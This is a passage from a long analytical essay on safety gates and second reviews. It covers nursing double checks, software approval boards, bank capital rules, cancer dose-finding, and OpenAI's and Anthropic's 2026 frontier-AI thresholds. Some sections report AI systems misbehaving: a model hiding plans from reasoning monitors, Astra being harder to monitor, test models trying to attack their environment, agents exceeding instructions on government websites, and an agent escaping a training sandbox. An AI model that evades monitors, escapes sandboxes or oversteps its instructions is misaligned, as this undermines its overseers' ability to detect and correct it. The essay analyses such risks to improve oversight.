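All this assumes that a second check is worth having. Hospitals have used second checks for decades, and many require two nurses to check certain medicines before a patient gets them. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama et al., 2020) reviewed 13 studies and found insufficient evidence that double checking reduces errors or harm.

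One of the most careful studies is *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook and colleagues, 2021). Researchers watched nurses give 5,140 doses at a children's hospital. Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of them, and nurses nearly always did some form of double check on those doses. But double-checked doses were not significantly less likely to contain an error. Each check took 6.4 minutes on average, or about 107 hours per 1,000 doses.

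The likely reason is that only 1% of the compulsory checks were independent, meaning that the second nurse worked out the answer without knowing the first nurse's. In over 90% of cases, the second nurse already knew the first nurse's answer. A nurse who hears "five millilitres, right?" mostly checks whether five sounds reasonable.

Errors were less common when nurses did a double check that policy didn't require. Perhaps people check properly when they have a reason to worry, but careful nurses may also be more likely to ask for a check. These studies are observational, so they can't separate the two explanations. In a randomised simulation by Douglass and colleagues (2018), all the nurses working under a double-check procedure noticed a wrong vial, compared with 54% of those who checked alone. Only a third of the double-check group noticed a wrong dose, though this was still more than the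 9% of nurses who noticed it alone.

A second person can catch errors, but requiring their signature usually doesn't make them assess the evidence independently. The refund firm's auditor should therefore form a view of the evidence before reading the head of customer service's decision.

### Outside approval of software changes

Software companies have a similar problem with approval boards. In *Accelerate* (2018), Forsgren, Humble and Kim report on surveys of software professionals by DORA, a research programme they founded that is now at Google. Teams that needed approval from a manager or board outside the team released changes less often, took longer to deliver them and took longer to recover from failures. Outside approval did not correlate with the share of changes that failed. They conclude that outside approval is worse than having no approval process, and recommend review by colleagues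 together with automated tests.

DORA's explanation is that slow approval makes teams save up changes and release them together. A bundle of 50 changes is harder to check than one, and when it fails, the cause is harder to find. An outside manager who reads a summary at a weekly meeting is also unlikely to spot a bug that the team's own programmers missed.

This is a serious argument against having the auditor sign every small change to the refund agent, but a weaker one against sign-off for major expansions. The surveys rely on what people say about their own organisations, and a company may have added approval boards because its software kept failing. They also count a broken button and a leaked database as the same kind of failure. Most failed changes are easy to reverse, and for those a firm should rely on testing and quick repairs.

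### When a second signature helps

A second reviewer helps much more when their mistakes differ from the first's, as the earlier example of 10,000 proposed expansions shows. The floor and a careful judge together let through 60 unsafe expansions. Suppose the firm adds an auditor who rejects 80% of unsafe expansions and 5% of safe ones.

| How the auditor works | Unsafe expansions approved |
|---|---|
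| No auditor | 60 |
| The auditor's mistakes are independent of the judge's | 12 |
| Half of the 60 have a fault that the auditor can't see either | 36 |
| The judge and the auditor each rely on the other | 60 |

In the last row, the judge expects the auditor to catch problems and approves 40% of the unsafe expansions that pass the floor, instead of 20%. The auditor assumes the judge has looked carefully and rejects only half of the unsafe expansions the judge approved. The firm pays for two reviewers but ends up with as many unsafe expansions as it had with one careful judge.

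A truly independent auditor prevents 48 unsafe approvals but blocks about 385 safe expansions. The auditor is therefore worth having if an unsafe approval does more than about eight times as much harm as a wrongly blocked expansion. With the shared blind spot, that threshold rises to 16 times. The refund firm, which puts the ratio at 20, should have an auditor in both cases. A firm whose mistakes do little harm and can be reversed probably shouldn't have one.

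People who never speak to each other still often share blind spots. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An experimental evaluation of the assumption of independence in multiversion programming*, had students at two universities separately write 27 versions of the same program, then ran every version on a million test cases. Two or more versions failed on the same case 1,255 times, far more often than if their mistakes had been independent, partly because different students found the same parts of the problem hard.

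Reviewers who use the same methods may share blind spots, and two copies of the same AI model are especially likely to. If a company's safety team and an outside assessor both look for deception by reading a model's written reasoning, a model that keeps its plans out of that reasoning will get past both. An assessor who instead examines the training data or the model's internal workings might notice what the safety team missed, so a company should choose its second reviewer partly for having different methods.

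Reliance on the other reviewer is easier to detect. Before the auditors start on the 7,752 drafts, someone from the board's office can add 20 drafts with known serious errors, then remove them before anyone counts the results. An auditing team that catches 80% of errors will find at least 13 of the 20 about 97% of the time, while a team that has become careless and catches 40% will do so about 2% of the time. The firm can test the auditor's reading of approval files in the same way, for example with an old file whose sample size has been changed.

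## How the gates of OpenAI and Anthropic held up in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic entered 2026 with written rules about when to stop work on a dangerous model. That year an OpenAI model reached the company's top danger level for the first time, and OpenAI slowed down for a few weeks and then released it. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, which it had never publicly used.

### How OpenAI's thresholds work

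OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers three dangerous abilities: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research itself. It deals only with "severe harm", meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. For each ability, a model reaches the High threshold if it makes an existing danger much worse, and the Critical threshold if it creates a new kind of danger. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

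OpenAI can't deploy a model rated High until its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. A model rated Critical also needs such safeguards during development, because someone could steal it or it could misbehave before release.

OpenAI runs automated tests on each covered model before deployment and has fixed in advance the scores that suggest a model may have crossed a threshold. The internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results, and the finding also reflects "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, including how reliable the tests were. The group can decide that the model has crossed the threshold, decide that it hasn't, or ask for more research. A score alone therefore doesn't trigger the floor, which takes effect only once people have found that the model crossed the threshold.

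OpenAI's framework treats any one-off test as a lower bound on what a model can do, because people keep finding ways to get more out of a model. This is a good reason to let staff declare a threshold crossed despite a low score, but not to let them dismiss a high one. If OpenAI allowed judgment only in the stricter direction, a faulty test would sometimes hold back a harmless model, but the company could repair the test and run it again.

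OpenAI's framework requires the company to "halt further development" of a model that reaches Critical until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. This is less binding than it sounds, because OpenAI had not specified such a standard when it published this version of the framework in April 2025, and the appendix of example safeguards covers only the High level. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. If it didn't, the people who wanted to resume work would be writing the conditions for resuming during the halt.

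Another clause allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without similar protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. The reasoning is that attackers who can use the rival's model gain little from OpenAI's. But if OpenAI's safeguards stopped 95% of attacks and the rival's stopped 40%, OpenAI could drop to 45% and still be more protective. Only the condition about overall risk would prevent this, and OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met. The company didn't invoke this clause when it announced its decisions about Astra.

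### From the first warning to release

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| August 7 | Announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, and paused the Astra work that fell short of new security controls |
| August 18 | Disclosed a two-week pause in some training, kept its largest planned training run on hold, and promised to revise the framework |
| August 28 | Restarted the large run |
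| September 1 | Confirmed that Astra was Critical, and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
| September 3 | Released Astra |

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that, after several days of tests and expert assessments, the company concluded on the night of August 6 that it could no longer rule out the Critical level. It tightened security around its more capable models and began monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent. It paused only the activities that didn't yet meet the new controls, so some work on Astra continued.

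Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required the slowdown, and that this may have been the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risks.

The Critical threshold doesn't explain the whole delay, though. OpenAI later wrote that the two-week pause, which covered some of Astra's training, followed the Hugging Face break-in in July. Astra wasn't involved in the break-in, so the company might have paused even without the threshold. The threshold's effect is easier to see in the stricter security and extra monitoring that OpenAI applied to Astra.

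### The evidence behind the approval

In OpenAI's test results as of September 1, Astra refused 91.5% of requests that tried to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If an attacker's attempts succeeded independently at the remaining 8.5% rate, ten attempts would have a 59% chance of at least one success. OpenAI also screens conversations with separate classifiers and is stricter with high-risk accounts, and it planned to give Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers first. These safeguards may work very well together, but the framework doesn't set a maximum failure rate for them.

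OpenAI also ran tests designed to get the models to attack the systems around them instead of solving the assigned task. Sol, running without its production safeguards, attempted this in 56% of the tests, and Astra in none. The strength of Astra's result depends on the number of tests. If there were 100, zero attempts would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as high as about 3%. Astra may also have behaved better because it detected signs of a test.

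OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release, reports that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol because it has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to reveal misbehaviour there. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. OpenAI counts this as evidence of better alignment, but a drop in flags can also mean that the monitors miss more. If they caught 80% of Sol's serious misbehaviour and only 40% of Astra's, Astra would get half as many flags while misbehaving just as often. Nothing in OpenAI's results suggests a drop that large, and the other tests also favoured Astra. OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing that Astra is harder to monitor, but this makes an approval that relies partly on monitoring less convincing.

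### Did OpenAI's floor work?

There is a good case that OpenAI's gate held up. OpenAI acted when it couldn't rule out danger, rather than waiting for proof of it as NASA did the night before the Challenger launch. It held back its largest run, and it says the new security requirements brought "great cost and delays" to its research. It used the time to make real repairs, such as isolating research systems from the internet.

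Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a positive sign, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). She argued that companies should take enough time to meet reasonable safety standards and that no fixed delay suits every case. By that test, a short pause is no reason for suspicion, because waiting six months has no benefit if engineers can isolate a network properly in three weeks.

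The case that the floor failed starts with the instruction to halt. On August 7 OpenAI hadn't yet found that Astra was Critical, so it could argue that the instruction didn't apply. It made the finding on September 1, four days after the large run had restarted, and declared in the same post that the safeguards were good enough. OpenAI therefore never publicly described Astra as Critical and its safeguards as inadequate at the same time. A floor that takes effect only when a company makes a formal finding has little force if the company can finish its preparations before making the finding.

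OpenAI also decided for itself what counted as sufficient. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, had noted that the sections on safeguards set no level of assurance, and concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". That criticism looks stronger after Astra, because outsiders can read the test results but have no pass mark to compare them with.

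About three weeks after the release, OpenAI again stopped training its latest models. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the pause came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites during the summer. In one case, agents took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet. OpenAI promised to resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, so restarting once again depended on the company's own judgment.

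The government website incidents dated from the summer, so they don't show that the safeguards OpenAI approved in September failed. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) may matter more, because it reports that the September pause followed an agent's escape from a training sandbox. If the agent escaped after OpenAI introduced the stricter isolation it required for restarting the large run, the company restarted too soon.

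The Critical threshold seems to have worked as a strong indicator. It led OpenAI to do a great deal of extra safety work and probably delayed Astra's release. But the evidence doesn't show that it worked as a floor, because nobody outside OpenAI can identify a result that would have kept Astra from customers.

### What would settle the argument

Dated drafts of the requirements for Critical models would be the most useful evidence of whether OpenAI's floor held. If OpenAI wrote the requirements down in early August and then worked until Astra met them, the floor held in substance, though not in public view. If the requirements changed as Astra's results came in, it did not hold. OpenAI wrote at least some of its stronger security requirements under pressure in the weeks after the Hugging Face incident, but that doesn't show that it made them easier to meet.

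It would also help to know which requirements Astra failed. A demanding standard usually produces some failures, and the record should show whether OpenAI then improved the safeguard or relaxed the requirement. The Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, with any dissent, would show whether the people who knew most agreed that Astra was ready. Some people who might have helped left OpenAI before mid-August, including, according to Axios, the head of safety systems, the head of ethics and two other senior safety figures.

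Outsiders may eventually see some of this. The assessors named in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* could ask for the dated requirements even if OpenAI won't let them publish every detail.

The absence of a disaster since September is much weaker evidence. Suppose releasing Astra carried a 10% chance of severe harm per year, which almost everyone would consider far too high. Three months would still pass without such harm about 97% of the time.

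### The missing new framework

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported in August that OpenAI had promised to rewrite its Preparedness Framework. The new version doesn't seem to have appeared by early December. The posts on OpenAI's *Safety* page from October 7 to November 9 cover subjects such as a tool for stopping AI workloads and new protections for teenagers, but none is a new framework. OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework in May, before it made the promise.

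OpenAI has published parts of a possible replacement. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 28, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. This would move the gate earlier, which makes sense after incidents during training and testing. But these were initial guidelines, and OpenAI was still working on a framework to implement them.

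On November 30 Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, proposing that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. A company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. They suggested measuring capability by *perplexity*, a score of how well a model predicts text. They wrote that the September pause had come "at a real competitive cost", which is why they want rules that bind everyone.

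Perplexity has one clear advantage over holistic judgment, because two laboratories that test the same model on the same text should get the same number. But it may not track the danger closely, since two models that predict text equally well can differ greatly in what they can do with tools. The proposal also isn't a gate yet because, as Constantin notes, it doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that ignored the rules.

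### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It divided models into safety levels, each with its own safeguards. The company would pause training more powerful models if they were about to become more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Version 2, in October 2024, restated the levels as a list of capability thresholds, each with required safeguards that were, at least on paper, a binding minimum.

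The promise had an exception in a footnote to version 2. Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. OpenAI's clause has a similar purpose, but it requires OpenAI to remain safer than the rival, which Anthropic's clause did not.

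Anthropic once lowered its floor just before it had to meet it. In May 2025 the company couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 would give dangerous help to people making weapons of mass destruction, so it applied a stricter level of safeguards as a precaution. About a week earlier, it had narrowed that level's security standard so that it no longer required protection against theft by employees who already had access to systems that handle the model's weights. Defending against such employees is very hard, and the change may have been realistic. But the refund firm forbids changes to its floor while an application is pending because nobody can tell at that point whether a change is realistic or just convenient.

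Another threshold, whether a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, became hard to apply. When the company released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the model had already reached the top of most of the automated tests meant to rule this out. Anthropic acknowledged that ruling it out had become more subjective. It based its decision mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought that better tools could enable the model to replace such a researcher within three months.

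The survey respondents knew the work and had used the model, so their opinions were useful. But their employer would have faced much stricter requirements if they had answered yes. A threshold that depends on such a survey is a judged decision, even if the policy calls it something else.

### What replaced the promise

Later that month, version 3.0 dropped the commitment to pause. Anthropic separated what it would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do, and moved many of the strictest safeguards into the second group.

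The policy replaces the old promise with Risk Reports, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. Each report describes what Anthropic's models can do, how they might cause a catastrophe, which safeguards it has and how much risk remains. The policy also introduces a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals. One goal is a central record of Anthropic's important development work, which AI systems could search for signs of misconduct. Anthropic grades its own progress, and missing a goal doesn't stop anything.

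Anthropic kept a weaker form of the pause. TIME reported that the company would delay development if its leaders believed both that Anthropic was ahead in the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Anthropic would therefore not have to delay if its leaders were unsure it was ahead, even if they considered the risk significant.

Unlike a threshold, a Risk Report covers the total risk, including dangers nobody has written a test for, and it gives critics specific claims to dispute. But it works like a written rationale, so even an alarming report does not automatically block the next model.

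### Karnofsky's defence

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and had earlier promoted commitments like "if a model can do this, we will do that", defended the change. He argued, among other things, that hard commitments had distorted the company's safety work. This could happen if a model can't go ahead until engineers have met a security standard written two years earlier, because they will work through that standard even after a different weakness has become more dangerous.

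Another argument is that even honest people are reluctant to declare a threshold crossed when doing so has severe consequences. Suppose that overlooking a crossed threshold does 100 units of harm, and that declaring it prevents all of this harm. If the declaration leads to extra work that does 2 units of harm, a sensible company makes it whenever the chance of a crossing exceeds 2%. If it forces training to stop, which does 40 units of harm, the company waits until the chance exceeds 40%. The harsher rule therefore makes the company slower to admit danger, even if it weighs everyone's interests fairly. A company that gives its own losses extra weight will wait even longer.

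The two companies' actions partly fit this argument. Anthropic applied its stricter level in 2025 when it had the safeguards ready, and OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical on the day it judged the safeguards sufficient. But a responsible company would also prepare safeguards before it needed them, so the timing alone is weak evidence. On August 7, OpenAI also admitted that Astra might be Critical when much of its research did not yet meet the new security controls. It could do this partly because it treated the consequence as a partial pause. A rule that clearly required it to stop all work might have made the admission much harder.

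Anthropic's leaders also argued that stopping alone would achieve little. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, told TIME that a pause wouldn't help anyone if competitors continued at full speed. If Anthropic stops and a less careful company takes its customers and researchers, the world may end up less safe.

### The critics' replies

Critics answered that a commitment matters most when it is hard to keep. Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise, and it had included an escape clause for reckless competitors. By removing the whole commitment, it no longer had to show that the clause's conditions were met. Outsiders also have less reason to believe its next promise, because it dropped this one as it was becoming hard to keep.

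Chris Painter, METR's policy director, raised a different worry with TIME, that without yes-or-no thresholds, danger can increase gradually and no single step sets off an alarm. Each Risk Report might find slightly more risk than the last and still conclude that going ahead is acceptable. NASA's engineers came to accept O-ring damage in this way, despite detailed reviews.

A rule that requires a pause when a model crosses a threshold can prevent more harm than one that requires only a report, even if it makes companies less willing to admit crossings. Suppose a company admits 30% of crossings under the pause rule and 90% under the reporting rule. If a pause prevents 90% of the harm from an admitted crossing and a report prevents 10%, the pause rule prevents 27% of all the harm, and the reporting rule prevents 9%. Reports would have to prevent at least 30% of the harm from admitted crossings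 to do as well. They might, if they lead governments to act or staff to fix problems early, but nobody has measured this.

Karnofsky's side can reply that the calculation leaves out the harm a pause does by letting less careful rivals catch up. That objection is fair, and its strength depends on how much safer Anthropic is than those rivals. But letting someone who loses nothing from a pause decide whether the model has crossed the threshold would address the reluctance to declare a crossing better than removing the pause. Anthropic could also have replaced the research threshold, which had become a matter of opinion, and kept the pause for thresholds it could measure.

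The critics make the stronger case about the pause, and Karnofsky makes the stronger case about the thresholds. Anthropic was right to stop pretending that a survey could settle a question with such large consequences, but it should have repaired its no-go rule rather than removed it.

### From version 3.0 to the August report

The later versions added checks, such as the Trust's power to ask for outside reviews, but as of version 3.4 in July they hadn't restored the promise. The old escape clause, a footnote that let Anthropic lower its safeguards without asking anyone outside management, survives in the rule on marginal risk. That rule is better because it requires approval from the board and the Trust. But the footnote was an exception to a rule that required a pause, and the policy no longer has such a rule.

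On August 14, four days before OpenAI described its pause, Anthropic published a 186-page report and said that its most capable models wouldn't need a pause if the company followed the safeguards in the report. Axios pointed out that the companies had swapped roles, since Anthropic had usually been more cautious in public.

Anthropic may have been right, since a company with better safeguards has less reason to stop. But its conclusion depended on people following the safeguards, and they hadn't always done so. According to the same Axios article, Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to other systems during tests because someone had accidentally left the tests connected to the internet. Anthropic could have named in advance the lapses that would make it stop, such as another test mistakenly connected to the internet. Its staff would then have known to stop after such a lapse,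 without first having to agree on whether the risk was still acceptable.

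## Which combinations work together

The parts of a gate can make up for each other's weaknesses, but they can also undermine each other. Cancer researchers, American bank regulators and the EU, in its AI code, have each combined fixed limits with human judgment, but they differ in which decisions they leave to judgment.

### Choosing a dose of a new cancer drug

The first trial of a cancer drug in people is usually meant to find the highest dose patients can tolerate. Doctors treat a few patients at a low dose and use the results to decide the next dose, so each decision is a small gate. *A hybrid design for dose‐finding oncology clinical trials* defines the maximum tolerated dose as the highest one at which no more than a set share of patients, such as 30%, suffer a serious side effect. A higher dose harms too many people, and a lower one may make a useful drug fail in later trials.

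In the early years, most trials used a fixed rule called "3+3". Doctors give a dose to three patients and raise it if none has a serious side effect. If one does, they give the same dose to three more patients and raise it only if none of those three has a serious side effect. Otherwise they stop raising it. Frankel, Garrett‐Mayer and Krailo (2022), in *Explicit underdose control based on toxicity*, call such rules simple and transparent, and doctors can apply them without a statistician. But testing a dose on only three to six patients gives little information about it. If a dose seriously harms 45% of patients, doctors following the rule will still raise it 23% of the time. If it harms 25%, which is tolerable, they will stop there 40% of the time.

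A newer method, *escalation with overdose control*, makes better use of the results. Before the trial, statisticians choose a model of how side effects increase with the dose. After each group of patients, they update the model and calculate the chance that each dose exceeds the maximum tolerated dose. Doctors may not give a dose if that chance is above a preset limit, often 25%.

Suppose a team considers three possibilities for a new drug, though real models allow for many more. The table gives the share of patients who would suffer a serious side effect at each dose.

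| The drug is | 20 mg | 40 mg | 60 mg | 80 mg | Chance before the trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 2% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Moderate | 5% | 15% | 25% | 45% | 40% |
| Harsh | 15% | 35% | 50% | 70% | 30% |

Doses of 40 and 60 mg are too high only if the drug is harsh. The chance of that is 30%, so the trial has to start at 20 mg. If the first three patients have no serious side effects, the chance that the drug is harsh falls to 23%, and the committee running the trial may choose 40 or 60 mg. It still can't choose 80 mg, which is too high if the drug is moderate or harsh. One patient's blood test shows a possible sign of liver trouble, too slight to count as a serious side effect, so the committee picks 40 mg rather than 60 mg.

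One of the next three patients then has a serious side effect. The chance that the drug is harsh rises to 35%, and the following patients must get 20 mg whatever the committee thinks. If six more patients take 20 mg without serious side effects, that chance falls to 21% and the committee may try 40 mg again. The 25% limit therefore works as a floor, a rollback trigger and a condition for resuming, so nobody has to negotiate the terms for resuming after something has gone wrong.

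This is a hybrid gate only because the committee chooses among the permitted doses. *Toxicity‐dependent feasibility bounds for the escalation with overdose control approach* (Wheeler, Sweeting and Mander, 2017) describes a version in which the calculation also picks the dose, which is the highest the limit allows. In the example, it would have picked 60 mg despite the blood test. Statisticians can put some of the committee's judgment into the model. *Dose Finding in Oncology Trials Guided by Ordinal Toxicity Grades* (Tighiouart and Rogatko, 2024) describes a design that raises the dose by less after a moderate side effect. But a committee can also react to a warning that nobody thought to include in the model.

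The evidence for overdose control comes largely from simulations. In one comparison, a Bayesian design that estimates these chances performed about as well as the *continual reassessment method*, an older approach that also updates a model after each patient. It also avoided some of the problems the older method had caused in a real trial. According to *GUIP1*, a paper on software for such trials, the limit on overdoses is the main difference between overdose control and the older method. So the limit probably reduces accuracy only slightly, though the simulated results depend on assumptions about how the drug behaves.

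*GUIP1* also says that the method keeps the expected share of patients who get too high a dose within the limit. With a 25% limit and 30 patients, that is at most 7.5 patients on average. But this depends on the model. If the team had put the chance of a harsh drug at 10%, the first patient could have received 60 mg.

Some trials also raise the limit on a schedule, and Wheeler and colleagues point out that some versions of the method may then recommend a higher dose just after a patient has had a severe reaction. In the example, a limit that had risen to 40% by the third group would have allowed 60 mg straight after the serious side effect at 40 mg. For the same reason, an AI developer that plans to relax a floor over time should make each relaxation depend on good results rather than on the date.

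### Banks that must close

American bank regulators use a fixed measure, *capital*, to determine when they must act. A bank's capital is roughly what it owns minus what it owes, and it absorbs losses before depositors or their insurer have to. After hundreds of banks failed in the 1980s, Congress required regulators to sort banks into five categories by capital and to act more severely as capital falls, a system called *prompt corrective action*.

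*Bank Regulation* (2011), a review by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, describes the rules for banks that run short of capital. A bank whose capital falls below 8% of its risk-weighted assets must produce a plan to restore its capital. Once a stricter measure of capital falls to 2% of total assets, regulators generally have to close the bank within 90 days.

Regulators can depart from this deadline only if the bank's main federal regulator and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) both agree and document why another course would better protect the insurance fund. The FDIC is a good choice of second signatory because it pays insured depositors if the bank fails. But it is also the main federal regulator of many state-chartered banks, and for those banks the exception doesn't require a second agency's agreement.

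The financial crisis was the system's first hard test. Between January 2006 and September 2010, 569 banks fell into the three lowest categories, and 270 of them failed. All 270 failures cost the insurance fund money, although preventing such losses was a main purpose of the system. The median loss was 27.7% of the bank's assets, compared with 29.1% for the 25 banks that failed without first falling into those categories. After GAO adjusted for differences in the banks' condition, the gap was 1 to 3 percentage points and not statistically significant.

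This comparison covers only banks that failed, so it misses some possible benefits. FDIC officials told GAO that banks often hold extra capital to stay clear of the thresholds, which may prevent some failures. A floor is also meant to help officials resist pressure, and regulators said the rules help state officials close a bank when they are under heavy pressure to give it more time.

The main weakness was using capital as the measure, because capital falls only after a bank has recorded its losses, and by then it may be too late to save the bank. Nearly half of the failed banks had been undercapitalised for six months or less. Bad loans, a shortage of easily sold assets and heavy lending to one sector were all warning signs a year or two ahead.

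Regulators had noticed many of these warnings. Of 252 failed banks that GAO checked, 82.5% had been on a watch list within two years of failing, and the median time from listing to failure was 631 days. But regulators were not required to act on a listing. In a sample of 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, about 28% had faced no enforcement action until the last 90 days before failure. That share fell to about 8% for later failures.

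### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank had the same problem on a much larger scale. At the end of 2022, ten weeks before the bank failed, its parent company's core capital was 12% of risk-weighted assets, above the average for banks of similar size, according to GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024).

The bank had put customers' deposits into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. Because it said it would hold many of these bonds until they matured, their lower market value did not reduce its reported capital. By the end of 2022, these unrecorded losses exceeded $15 billion, or 89% of the bank's core capital, according to GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2023).

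On March 8, 2023, Silicon Valley Bank announced that it had sold bonds at a loss and needed new capital. The next day customers tried to withdraw about $42 billion, a quarter of all deposits, and a day later regulators closed the bank. The Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) reports an estimated cost to the deposit insurance fund of about $16.1 billion. A rule that gives a bank 90 days after its capital runs out would have been too slow to help.

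Human judgment also failed. Federal Reserve examiners had criticised the bank's risk management since 2018, but until 2022 they gave it the highest rating for its ability to meet withdrawals. In 2021 they found "foundational shortcomings" in how it prepared for a run. They began drafting an enforcement action in August 2022 and hadn't finished it when the bank failed seven months later.

GAO wants Congress to add triggers based on other measures, such as exposure to interest rates. FDIC officials replied that the factors behind past crises might not matter in the next one. Federal Reserve officials worried that more specific criteria for enforcement would limit examiners' discretion. Both objections to binding triggers are reasonable. GAO tested a model of bank failure on data from early 2008. Banks that later failed without a capital warning had an average 20% chance of failing within a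 year, according to the model, compared with 3% for healthy banks. If the model was accurate, closing every bank with a 20% risk would close four sound banks for each one that was about to fail.

A warning that someone must answer avoids this. Since August 2023, FDIC examiners have had to consider enforcement when a bank leaves a serious concern uncorrected for a whole examination cycle, and if they decide not to escalate, they must justify that decision to their managers in writing. Under this rule, they would have had to consider action as early as 2019 against Signature Bank, which failed the same weekend as Silicon Valley Bank. In practice, the FDIC acted the day before the bank closed. The rule might not have saved Signature, because examiners could have written a weak justification, but they would have found it harder to explain four years of inaction.

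According to GAO's page on its recommendations, Congress had not acted by February 2026, and the Federal Reserve was still evaluating its procedures in August.

### When a limit should have an exception

Unlike the refund agent's floor, the closure deadline has an exception. Halac and Yared (2020), in *Commitment versus Flexibility with Costly Verification*, work out when exceptions are worth having. In their model, a manager knows better than headquarters how much a project needs, but wants to spend more than headquarters would. Headquarters can pay to check the manager's information.

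If checking takes few enough resources, the best rule is a threshold with an escape clause. The manager may choose any amount up to the threshold. A manager who needs much more can ask for a check, and then gets the amount the facts justify.

Suppose the head of customer service may set the refund agent's payment limit anywhere up to $250, and checking the case for a higher limit costs $3,000. The check is worth paying for if a $400 limit would save $10,000 a year in staff time, but not if a $260 limit would save $700, so in the second case the rule should hold the manager to $250. The check also prevents a manager with ordinary needs from getting a higher limit by pretending to have exceptional ones.

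Halac and Yared also prove that headquarters should never check everyone, however little checking costs. A single low limit is nearly right for the people who need least, so checking them would cost more than correcting the small error is worth.

When checks are more expensive, a more unusual rule can be better. Headquarters might let the manager choose any limit up to $250 freely, check requests between $250 and $600, and also offer a limit of $1,000 without a check. A manager who needs $400 would accept the check rather than take the $1,000 limit, because even someone who likes high limits doesn't want one that exposes the firm to so much fraud. Headquarters saves the cost of checking the largest requests.

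But this works only if headquarters keeps the $1,000 limit even though everyone knows it is too high. If headquarters would step in afterwards, the threshold with an escape clause is again the best rule whenever checking is worthwhile. A board will step in if it sees its agent paying out far too much, so that simpler rule is the relevant one for a deployment gate.

The main results assume that a check reveals the truth. An exception should therefore depend on facts that an outsider can establish for much less than a mistake would cost. An exception for the auditing software that mistook dollars for euros meets this standard, because someone can compare the 40 disputed refunds with bank records in two hours. An exception based on "the agent will be more careful with real money" does not, because nobody can check that before the agent has the money. The bank closure exception meets it only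 in part, because the FDIC can examine the bank's books but can only forecast whether waiting will save money.

An exception like this leaves the floor just as binding, because the firm writes the condition before the audit and the outsider decides only whether the facts meet it.

### The EU's acceptance decision

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which companies can sign voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act, mostly prescribes the steps for making the decision. Its chapter on "systemic" risks, the large-scale dangers of the most advanced models, requires signatories to specify criteria for accepting these risks and determine whether their model's risks are acceptable. They must then base their decision to develop, sell or use the model on that finding, according to the summary at artificialintelligenceact.eu.

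The law firm Gilbert + Tobin explains that the company compares each risk with predefined tiers before release. It also adds a safety margin for gaps in its tests and doubts about its safeguards.

| Design | Fixed in advance | Left to judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Overdose control | The model, what counts as a serious side effect, the limit on the chance of an overdose | Which permitted dose to give |
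| Prompt corrective action | Capital ratios, required actions, the closure deadline | Action before capital falls; exceptions to the deadline |
| EU Code | The duty to set tiers, add a margin and decide whether the risk is acceptable | Where the tiers lie, how large the margin is, whether the risk is acceptable |

Under the EU Code, the company writes the standard it has to meet. This makes some sense, because regulators know less than developers about new models, and a number written into the Code in 2025 could soon have become useless. But a company can follow every step in the Code and still set a tier so high that no model reaches it. A tier sets a minimum standard only if the company has also written down which safeguards a model in that tier must have and how well they must work. OpenAI published no such pass mark before it released Astra.

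A company should choose its safety margin when it sets the tier, because the margin is easier to loosen later. Suppose the dangerous tier begins when a model solves 50% of a set of hacking tasks. Past models gained about 6 points after release as users found better ways to prompt them, and repeated tests of the same model differ by up to 5 points. A margin of 11 points would be reasonable, so the company should treat any score of 39% or more as reaching the tier. If it chooses the margin after a model has scored 43%, somebody will have a good argument for 5 points, which would raise the threshold to 45% and leave the model below it.

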